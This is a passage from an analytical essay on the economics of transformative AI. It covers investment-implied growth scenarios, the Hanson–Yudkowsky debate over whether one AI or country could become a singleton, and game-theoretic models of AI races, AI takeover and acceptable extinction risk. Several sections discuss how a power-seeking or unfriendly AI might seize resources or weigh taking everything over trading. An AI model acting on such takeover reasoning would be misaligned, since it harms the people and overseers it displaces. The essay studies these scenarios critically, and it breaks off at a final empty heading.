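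In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates do not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations, one of the topics in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### What the spending on AI implies

Silicon Valley's spending on AI suggests something very different. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become for that investment to pay off.

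Before the boom, the five firms spent $155 billion a year. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, that was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the firms are on course to spend about $2.45 trillion, including an estimate for 2027. After replacing what wears out, they would have about 2.7 times as much capital as before. In the model, firms want capital in proportion to its productivity, so the spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector also rises about 2.7-fold.

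Because the sector is small, one such boom adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

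Only the moderate scenario follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than estimating it. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* advises treating the other two scenarios as unlikely extremes, although the model gives them a combined probability of 75%. The "singularity" adds about 8% a year to growth, well short of Nordhaus's 20%.

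Even the moderate scenario relies on the firms' judgement. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as telecoms companies were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each firm may be spending as though it will win most of the market, which they can't all do. Wachter and Wachter calculated the rise in productivity each firm would have to expect if it believed it would be the only survivor. The figures ranged from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so the firms seem to expect large gains even on that assumption.

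Optimism can also create some of the evidence that seems to justify it. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), optimism raises share prices, investment and real interest rates. If it lasts long enough, the economy keeps the extra capital after the optimism fades. High investment and rising rates could therefore appear together even if no one had correctly foreseen an explosion.

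The model helps explain why interest rates are still low. It implies average long-run growth of about 7% a year, which would mean a real interest rate of 8% under the simple formula. But if people are moderately risk-averse, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point in the less favourable cases for bonds. The extra growth comes in rare jumps, with a 4% chance of one each year after 2030, so people still save in case the next one doesn't come. Heavy spending by AI firms is therefore compatible with low interest rates. But the spending is not evidence of recursive self-improvement, because large sales of ordinary AI could also justify it.

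### Why economists' estimates differ so much

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects far less growth than even the moderate scenario. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote his 2024 estimate that over ten years AI will raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90%. The GDP estimate amounts to less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year.

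Acemoglu works out which tasks AI can do at a profit and how much it saves on each. If AI takes over work that accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and makes it 12% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.6%. For a large gain, AI has to affect many more tasks or save much more on each, and neither is likely to happen quickly if firms take years to adopt it.

Acemoglu leaves out the possibility that AI will transform scientific research, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. Charles Jones considered growth of perhaps 10% a year in a thought experiment about AI that innovates by itself. Most of the gap between Jones's figure and Acemoglu's comes from their different assumptions about research. Acemoglu's estimate therefore can't count as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since he excludes the process that would cause one.

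Their views of the next decade or two are closer than one would expect from those numbers. Agrawal and colleagues note that in Jones's recent work with Tonetti, output is only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. They also cite Jones's calculation that automating all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50% if everything else remained a bottleneck. The singularity that Davidson and colleagues get within six years is consistent with this, because they start counting only once AI has fully automated software research.

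Acemoglu's assumption about research looks weaker for research on AI itself than it did in 2024, since the laboratories now report that AI does a large part of that work. It has held up better for science as a whole, where experiments and clinical trials still take time. Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgement to remain necessary when data are scarce, and they would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational.

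Surveys suggest that most economists expect growth in that range or below it. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 poll of European economists about AI's effect on world growth over the next decade. Of the respondents, 64% chose an increase to 4–6% a year, though many added that they expected less, and 36% expected no change. In another survey, the median economist expected human-level AI after 2070 and the median AI researcher before 2050, but the answers depended on how the question was worded. Both surveys came before AI was writing most of the code at a leading laboratory, so they are a less reliable guide to what economists would say now.

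## Whether the leader of an explosion would become a singleton

An intelligence explosion might advance many companies and countries together, or it might put one far ahead of the rest. Growth figures and interest rates do not show which to expect. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts.

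Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

### Whether improvements stay with whoever makes them

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which uses its own tools to build better tools and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build ever better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without dominating any industry.

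Hanson thought more insight would hardly have helped, because most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of people who build and use them. In IEEE Spectrum he applied the same reasoning to whole economies and called it unlikely that one machine could improve itself unnoticed for a week and then take over the world. He expected growth to jump throughout the economy, with AI developers trading and copying one another's work.

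Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had to buy his chips from Intel and his electricity from a utility, so better software improved neither. The more of its own inputs a project makes, the more its improvements compound inside it. He illustrated this with a race to run emulated human researchers on extremely fast computers, in which the winner is one day ahead. If the emulations think ten thousand times as fast as people, that day gives them 27 years of research time. Yudkowsky used this story to argue that races become less stable as the competitors depend less on anyone else, though he did not expect events to follow it.

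He also expected AIs with different designs to have trouble sharing what they learned, because each would store it in a form the others could not read. Hanson answered that academics neglect compatibility but commercial software developers work hard at it. He thought the disagreement was about how much depends on an AI's architecture, meaning its basic design, and how much on its content, meaning the many details it has accumulated. One project can hardly get far ahead if content matters most and developers share it. If architecture matters most, a project needs many powerful insights to get far ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it a millionfold, but Hanson thought even that was not nearly enough to take over the world.

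Events since then have not clearly proved either man right. Language models improved through more data, more computing power and many small engineering advances, much as Hanson's account suggests. But Hanson thought emulated brains would probably come first, and they have not. Yudkowsky doubted that developers would build AIs that matched people in one speciality and could do nothing else, and today's leading models are general.

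He was half right about sharing, because developers seldom reuse the internals of a competitor's model but can train their own models on its output. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) lists such training among the reasons a technological lead is hard to protect. It adds that OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power.

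Christiano, another AI safety researcher, later debated Yudkowsky about how fast AI would take off. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that speed matters to control because, in a slow takeoff, ordinary political and economic competition among many parties would determine the outcome, and no one could steer it alone.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Growth mathematics can show what happens to a lead if nobody interferes with it. Take the simple idea production function from the opening section, in which technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year. Now add a follower who takes exactly the same path one year later. The table gives the leader's technology as a multiple of the follower's:

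| Year | Decelerating growth (p = 0.5) | Exponential growth (p = 1) | Accelerating growth (p = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 19 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 4 |
| 19.5 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 9 |

If a follower stays one year behind the leader, the relative gap between them shrinks when growth decelerates and widens when it accelerates. Coefficient Giving compares this to the Tour de France, where riders a fixed number of seconds apart spread out on a downhill stretch because they are all going faster. In its model, adopting AI late leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns that recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

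A rival that grows slightly more slowly falls even further behind than one that starts late. Suppose two developers start at the same level in the accelerating case, but one initially grows at 9% a year and the other at 10%. By year 19, the faster one is more than eight times as advanced. With exponential growth, it would be only 21% ahead.

Accelerating growth makes a lead large but not lasting. If technology reached a ceiling at 400 times its starting level, the leader would get there in year 19 and the follower in year 20, ending the lead. The leader would therefore have at most one year to stop the follower from catching up.

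### What the arithmetic leaves out

In the table, the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, followers hire the leader's staff, study its products, read its papers and sometimes steal its secrets. A follower that did no research but copied everything within six months would always be six months behind. In the accelerating case, the leader would then be 2.25 times as advanced in year 19 and four times as advanced in year 19.5, so the gap would be smaller than without copying but would still widen. If AI speeds up copying as much as invention, so that copying always takes as long as the leader's latest doubling, the leader is never more than twice as advanced.

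Companies also share suppliers and customers. A chipmaker that used the leading AI to design a better chip would want to sell it to everyone, including the leader's rivals. Hanson listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads are larger when earlier wins make later ones easier and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when competitors need one another's inputs, when information leaks, when firms share technical standards, and when antitrust law limits the winner. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's original list and suggested several more. He focused mostly on the advantage from earlier wins and on two of his own suggestions: how differently the competitors are designed, and how quickly a competitor can turn its output back into an input.

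Rivals can also act while the gap is still small. In the example, the leader is only 1.2 times as advanced in year 10 and 1.4 times in year 15, so a worried rival has years to buy more chips, form an alliance, demand inspections or threaten force. If it waits until the lead is obvious, it has only months. But a rival that looked only at the size of the gap would have little reason to worry in year 10.

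### How far ahead today's leaders are

Leads among AI developers are short. Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes at the top of its capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models overall.

Some people want to use open models to limit the leaders' power. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that under such a plan, companies worth a trillion dollars would have only four months to sell each exclusive model before an open one undercut them. He doubted that Americans would accept the plan.

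China is competitive in several inputs to AI research. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. China also accounted for nearly 70% of AI patents granted in 2024–25, though the number of patents is a poor measure of their value. But the United States has an advantage in capital, and an explosion that relied on AIs to do the research would depend less on the supply of human researchers.

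These figures are good evidence that no developer has a lasting lead now. They are weaker evidence about an explosion, because the same gap in time can become a much larger gap in technology:

| Time technology takes to double | Leader's advantage if seven weeks ahead | Leader's advantage if four months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| One month | 3 times | 16 times |
| One week | 128 times | 170,000 times |

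The scenario in the last row would require a drastic change in how developers build AI, since designing and running a large training run now takes months. With monthly doublings, a seven-week lead would be valuable but far from enough for world domination. A four-month lead would be a more serious advantage.

The time gap between developers could also change. They now keep pace partly because they all rely on human researchers, similar chips and published ideas. The first to automate its research might speed up months before the others. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration was higher for Anthropic's models alone than with other companies' models included, which may be a sign of this, but the difference is well within the estimates' uncertainty. The gap could instead shrink if AI makes research easier for everyone. Companies can also keep their best models to themselves, so a ranking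 of public models may miss a longer lead.

### Whether one firm could keep growing

An argument from the theory of the firm suggests that one company might end up doing everything even if it started with a modest lead. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying each piece of work on a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and negotiating a contract. A firm grows until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from someone else.

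Large organizations are hard to run because information gets lost between layers of management and because employees have interests of their own. Suppose every manager supervises ten people and each layer loses 5% of the information. A firm with 1,000 workers has three layers and keeps 86% of the information, while a firm with a million has six and keeps 74%. If AI managers and workers cut the loss to 0.1% per layer, the firms keep 99.7% and 99.4%, and the larger one is at almost no disadvantage. The owner could also run millions of copies of one well-tested AI, which might work towards the same goal without bonuses or supervision. Bostrom used a similar point to argue that an AI project could keep secrets better than a human organization.

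But AI could make markets cheaper to use too. Software that runs a huge company well could also find suppliers, draft contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. In Coase's theory, the size of firms depends on the difference between the two costs, so if AI cut both by 90%, firms might stay about the same size. Hanson made a related objection in his essay "Dreams of Autarky". He wrote that small groups that trade have always been far more capable than small groups that don't, though futurists tend to imagine self-sufficient colonies, factories and machines.

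A company of identical workers may also make the same mistakes. Competing firms try different things, and customers find out which work. A single firm could imitate this by running rival teams, but its owner would still decide which team to close, and no outside competitor could prove the owner wrong by succeeding.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from enormous firms to a singleton. Easier coordination explains why firms might become enormous, but every firm with good AI would benefit from it, so the result could be five enormous firms as easily as one. For one firm to dominate, it would need an additional advantage, such as a monopoly on the best AI.

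Forethought considers how a company with such a monopoly might outgrow the rest of the world. The company would control nearly all high-quality intellectual work, but it would also need factories, robots and power plants, and the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. In one example, the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubles once a year, as Forethought estimates it would just after AI matches people at most work, it ends with $1.7 trillion. For this reason, Forethought first thought the company was unlikely to outgrow the world. It later raised its estimate of the odds, because a company that had already been through an explosion in software might be able to design machinery that grows much faster.

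### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country starts with much greater resources than a company does. Forethought asks whether the leading AI country could come to produce over 99% of world output without attacking anyone. It deliberately leaves out the possibility that others would use force to stop that country.

In its basic model, each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its own economy, because output can buy more AI and robot labour. A country with twice the output of another grows twice as fast. Once the larger economy has grown tenfold, it is 11 times the size of the smaller one, and once it has grown a hundredfold, it is about 100 times the size.

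The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world in this way. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives a share of 73%, though a 25% share can't itself rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

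A bloc with a majority of world output would still have to grow a great deal to become a singleton. In the same model, a bloc that starts with 60% of world output reaches 99% only after its economy has grown almost 200-fold and the rest of the world's has tripled. A bloc that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold to reach 99%. If growth reaches a limit before then, the rest of the world remains a substantial power.

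Leaving the world trading system would also be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chip-printing machines come from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the United States would have to work out for itself how to build them. But the loss might not last long. If a break in trade cut output to a third of its previous level, an economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubled every month in seven weeks. A country that could clearly manage without trade might not need to leave, because it could bargain for terms that preserved its lead.

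Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. AI would be most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI would therefore, for example, advise German workers on how to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. American companies might collect much of the profit, but Germany could tax the factories and learn how they worked. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make.

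Leaks might become rarer as AI took over research, since fewer people would know the secrets and copies of an AI would be harder to bribe. By the time a rival had reverse-engineered a robot, a newer model might have replaced it. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading abroad. It is unsure whether any country would make that effort and thinks an alliance against authoritarian states is the most likely to try, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

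The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the others, and calls for American dominance in AI. But it proposes to achieve this partly by exporting technology, which is how followers catch up. The comparison also supports Hanson's view, because the Industrial Revolution enriched a group of countries that copied from one another, and Britain, which led it, never ruled the rest of the group.

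### From output to control

Even a country that produced nearly all of the world's output might not be a singleton, which, as Bostrom defines it, must also be safe from any threat to its supremacy. North Korea produces well under 0.1% of world output, yet its nuclear weapons make other countries very reluctant to attack it. A country that outproduced its rivals 99 to one would face several with much larger arsenals than North Korea's. It would become a singleton only if it could disable those weapons, defend itself against them or persuade their owners to give them up.

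An enormous technological lead might let the leader of an intelligence explosion become a singleton, but Yudkowsky himself described some of the difficulties. He wrote that machines that could build copies of themselves from raw materials might spread across the Earth in two days, though their owner would still have to design and debug weapons or surveillance before being able to govern. A week's lead might not be nearly enough. An AI that is brilliant at research would face the same problem, since a new weapon has to work in the world and not only on a computer.

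An alliance that outgrew everyone else would contain several governments, so it would be a singleton only if they merged or one took charge. Forethought points out that the alliance's members might hesitate to start outgrowing the rest, because if 51 of 100 equally wealthy people can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A common ideology or a binding agreement might reassure the members, and a single country has less to fear because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

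Governments would probably also limit what a company could do alone. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* describes one possible future in which private companies direct nearly all AI research and the American government buys what they invent. That arrangement might not last through an explosion. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, thought it very likely that any American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would nationalize the company responsible. If he is right, a state that already has an army would take over the company's lead.

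A small group could take the same route from inside a government. Forethought suggests that people who staged a coup could use obedient AI to run the state and the economy, and that they would then want to outgrow the rest of the world and have enough control to block trade that helps rivals. A coup would remove the domestic opposition that would otherwise make this difficult, but other countries would still have their weapons.

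A country could use space to make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could seize much more than 60% of the resources in space. If it could not, expanding into space would preserve its share without increasing it. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies are within reach.

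The outcome could be very unequal even without a singleton. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if AI comes to dominate economies and statecraft, every country without its own frontier AI may permanently lose the ability to compete. That could happen even if two or three powers had frontier AI and none of them controlled the others.

In Naudé's narrower kind of singleton, an AI itself dominates the planet, which raises the question of why it would trade. Yudkowsky expected an AI with unfriendly aims and a decisive lead to compare the gains from trading with the gains from taking everything. He illustrated this with invented payoffs of 10 and 1,000, which apply only if the AI has already won. Hanson expected many AIs, which would rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would endanger those rights if they robbed or killed people. His argument depends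 on the AIs having comparable strength, so it does not apply if one of them has pulled far ahead.

Expectations could also affect the outcome. Yudkowsky thought that for some technologies, no competitor can dominate while they all share their progress, but one will pull ahead if they stop. People who believe that the winner will take all then have a reason to stop sharing, and by stopping they make the belief true. Yudkowsky thought AI was a more extreme case, in which one project could win even after sharing everything up to the last discovery. Hanson saw no good evidence for that, and worried that a project that announced a plan to take over the world with AI might provoke a serious conflict even if the AI could not easily do it.

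## What economic models can and cannot say about a race, a takeover and life under a singleton

Developers who believe that the winner of an AI race will take everything have a reason to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety they would give up.

### How much safety a race costs

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at one and a disaster at zero. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team with an enmity of one thinks a rival's success is as bad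 as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly is slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. With n equally matched teams, each wins only one time in n, so the more teams there are, the less often a team suffers from its own shortcuts. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above one. Teams are therefore safer when skill matters much more than shortcuts (a high µ), and less safe when they have more rivals or hate them more.

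Knowing more makes teams behave differently. With an enmity of one, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, and the runner-up is usually closer with five teams than with two. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is low. Five teams can therefore be safer than two in the middle row, because the best of five is less likely to have low capability. Halving enmity helps a lot in some cases. For example, it would lower the 60% in the table to 20%.

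Today's developers publish test scores and often overtake one another, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. But the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going a little slower, and that every team knows how dangerous its shortcuts are. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, a single team in no hurry could still cause a disaster. If teams disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one will take the most shortcuts and gain an advantage. The model also assumes that the first AI ends the race, so it is no evidence that the leader would become a singleton.

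### Who stays in a winner-takes-all contest

Armstrong and colleagues fix the number of teams in advance. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would choose to enter. They use an all-pay contest, in which losers don't get their research spending back. With two teams, each has

chance of winning = a × x / (b + x + y)

Here x is the team's own research, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology could give it, and b measures how hard the problem is. The prize is worth one, and each unit of research costs c. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, provided it expects to at least break even.

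Only the team with the highest value of a/c − b enters. Suppose b is 2 and c is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the stronger team and 0.7 for the weaker. The stronger team does 6 units of research, has a 60% chance of winning and just breaks even. The weaker team stays out because each unit of research would cost it 0.1 and bring an expected return of less than 0.09.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of competitors will never be large. They consider this good news because Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually mean more danger. Naudé and Dimitri also point out that only about half a dozen teams could seriously compete. However, their model predicts a single competitor unless several are exactly matched, so it fits poorly with half a dozen unequal teams.

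The prediction depends on the stronger team wanting to win even if it makes no profit. If it wants to maximize profit instead, it does less research, which leaves room for the weaker team to compete. In the example, if the weaker team still cares only about winning, the stronger team does 0.9 units of research and the weaker one 4.1. The weaker team then has a 41% chance of success and the stronger one 10%. Changing only the stronger team's motive is enough to turn a one-team race into one that the weaker team will probably win, if either does.

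Naudé and Dimitri recommend taxing AGI at a rate that rises with how unfriendly it is. In the original example, a 50% tax would cut the stronger team's chance of success from 60% to 40%, and a tax above 75% would keep everyone out. They also want governments to offer second prizes for advanced AI that falls short of AGI, and to use public purchasing to require safety features. But a second prize works against the tax, because it encourages teams to do more research and, as Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge, makes AGI more likely. The model also doesn't show that any of these policies would make AI safer, because its teams choose only how much research to do. And the tax falls due only after someone has built an AI that dominates all others, when the government may be unable to collect it.

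Well-meaning competitors may not be able to make the race safe either. Gans (2023), in *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, models an organization whose funders are willing to give up profit to make AGI safe. Even if safe products are possible, the organization cannot reach AGI before for-profit firms do, and afterwards it has neither the incentive nor the ability to keep people from using those firms' unrestricted products.

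### Whether a power-seeking AI would hold back

Gans had earlier modelled the takeover itself, with a surprisingly reassuring result. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) starts with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and puts it in a "jungle" economy, an idea from the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which the strong take what they want from the weak. If the AI is stronger than everyone else and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all of them. If it starts out weak, it can invest in becoming stronger, and it will keep investing as long as the extra power brings in more resources than the investment uses up.

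Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in power. The paperclip AI would have the same trouble controlling a power-seeking AI that people have controlling the paperclip AI. The power-seeking AI would become stronger than its maker and use all the resources for its own goal, leaving none for paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. It still switches on AIs that do research, because they can't take anything from it.

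This result holds only if the paperclip AI is almost certain it would lose control. Suppose it has 1% of the world's resources, and would end up with all of them if the power-seeking AI stayed loyal and none if it didn't. If it values every paperclip equally, it should take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. An AI that valued additional paperclips less might be more cautious, but it would also have less reason to take over the planet.

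The two AIs must also have different goals, because by Gans's definition there is no control problem if they share one. An AI that could run copies of itself might therefore leave the pursuit of power to a copy that also wanted paperclips, although the copies' goals might diverge as they learned different things. Gans considers a similar case, in which one AI becomes more powerful while keeping its original goal. The takeover is then possible again, and he says his paper cannot settle whether such an AI could exist. He doubts that the paperclip AI could order the power-seeking AI it created to hand over what it took and then shut down, because the power-seeking AI could never be sure that its job was finished.

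Gans's model economy starts with only one AI. If there were several, an AI that held back could lose everything to one that didn't. An AI's caution also wouldn't stop a person from building a power-seeking AI directly, which Gans's VoxEU column *AI and the paperclip problem* calls the greater risk.

Even if the AI did hold back, Gans is too quick to conclude that having to trade for resources would keep it from making people worse off. Someone who sold it steel would gain, but other buyers would pay more for theirs. His argument is most useful against pessimists who think no agent can ever control a stronger one, because they have to explain why an AI would create an agent stronger than itself.

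### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, who expects weak links to slow an explosion, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how much risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. He also tries a 2% chance, and calls both risk figures "completely made up".

To compare extinction with growth, he needs a value for life. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

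yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

where the value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. At first, the left side is 1% × 6, or 6%, which is less than 10%. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra goods. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones calls this γ, and it is the same as θ in the interest-rate formula. Doubling someone's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar when γ is one and cuts it to a quarter when γ is two.

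If γ is one, the value of a year of life rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is two, consumption has to grow by only 57%, so people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the left side starts at 12% and people should never begin, for either value of γ.

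In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk at once when they switch on the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

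Infinite consumption is worth so little when γ is two because wellbeing has an upper limit. If death counts as zero and an average American's wellbeing today as six, no amount of wealth can raise it above seven. Going from six to seven justifies a risk of death of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide half of that gain, so the highest justified risk falls to about 7%.

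Longer lives have no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying because of AI. Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at two and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves it, because those generations live longer too.

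The most doubtful assumption is that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones recognizes that many people would disagree, since survivors can rebuild and have children. Giving extra weight to extinction would lower every figure in the table. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

The model helps explain why people disagree about AI even when they agree about the risk. With γ at two and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with half the average American's consumption should want to continue for 11 years, while someone with twice the average should want to stop immediately. Slides by Jones (2025) suggest that entrepreneurs may not be very averse to risk. If so, the people who decide whether to build AI may accept a chance of extinction that most others would refuse.

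Jones later took up spending on safety. DT Next quotes him as saying that the question first struck him as "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) includes a rough calculation. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, if the money actually reduced the risk. In most versions of his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile even with no weight given to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

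### Where the models break down

Jones's column for infinite consumption also shows how a model can leave the range in which it makes sense. If γ is one or less, infinite consumption is infinitely valuable, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers a higher γ. One can also reject the premise, since no real economy reaches infinite consumption. The premise matters little when γ is two, because replacing infinite consumption with 10% growth lowers the acceptable risk only from 7.1% to 4.9%. But when γ is one or less, the conclusion depends on consumption being infinite, so it is an artefact of the equation.

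Numbers estimated in one kind of economy may also be wrong in the next. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes how the basic equation for output has changed before. In the Malthusian age, land was scarce, and population grew until wages fell to subsistence. In the industrial age, labour was scarce, and wages rose to about 20 times subsistence. After AGI, he expects

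Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, and M is the machines that can replace it. An economist in 1700 could have measured correctly that better technology hardly raised wages in the long run, and would have been badly wrong about the next three centuries. Estimates of the return to research that rely on human researchers could fail in the same way once machines do the research. Korinek's last equation is itself an assumption, since nobody has data from an economy with AGI.

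Growth models usually assume that owners keep what they own and that governments enforce contracts. A takeover could end both. A model might then predict the machines' output correctly and still be wrong about who gets it. Gans's jungle model has no property rights, but it also has no alliances and assumes that the strong lose nothing by seizing resources. In practice, alliances and the losses from fighting are a large part of what protects weak countries from strong ones.

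Institutions could also fail without a sudden takeover. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could give governments despotic powers of surveillance, or strengthen private groups so much that governments lose their legitimacy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that elites who no longer need workers or soldiers would have less reason to support public education or democracy. People might also stop learning to do tasks that machines do better. He calls this a tail risk, but if it happened, output could shrink instead of accelerating. A growth model that holds institutions fixed would leave out this process.

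Prices are also hard to model under a singleton, because economists explain them mainly by competition among many buyers and sellers, and a singleton may have nobody to trade with. If one agent owns all the steel and every factory that uses it, steel has no market price. A machine that owned everything would still face opportunity costs, because it would have to choose between uses of scarce energy, but there might be no wages or interest rates. A democratic world republic could also be a singleton, and it could let billions of people trade as they do now.

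A singleton's goals matter even more, and economists can only assume them. Suppose a machine controls all output and puts a weight of one in a million on people's consumption and the rest on its own projects. If its utility is logarithmic in both, it gives people a millionth of its output. Once the economy has grown a millionfold, that share equals everything the world produces today. If its utility is instead linear, so that each extra unit counts as much as the last, it gives people nothing, however rich it becomes. These preferences are invented, but they show that the same technology and the same small concern for people can lead to prosperity or starvation, so any conclusion about welfare under such a singleton depends largely on the goals the economist assumes.

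### What conditional results can still show

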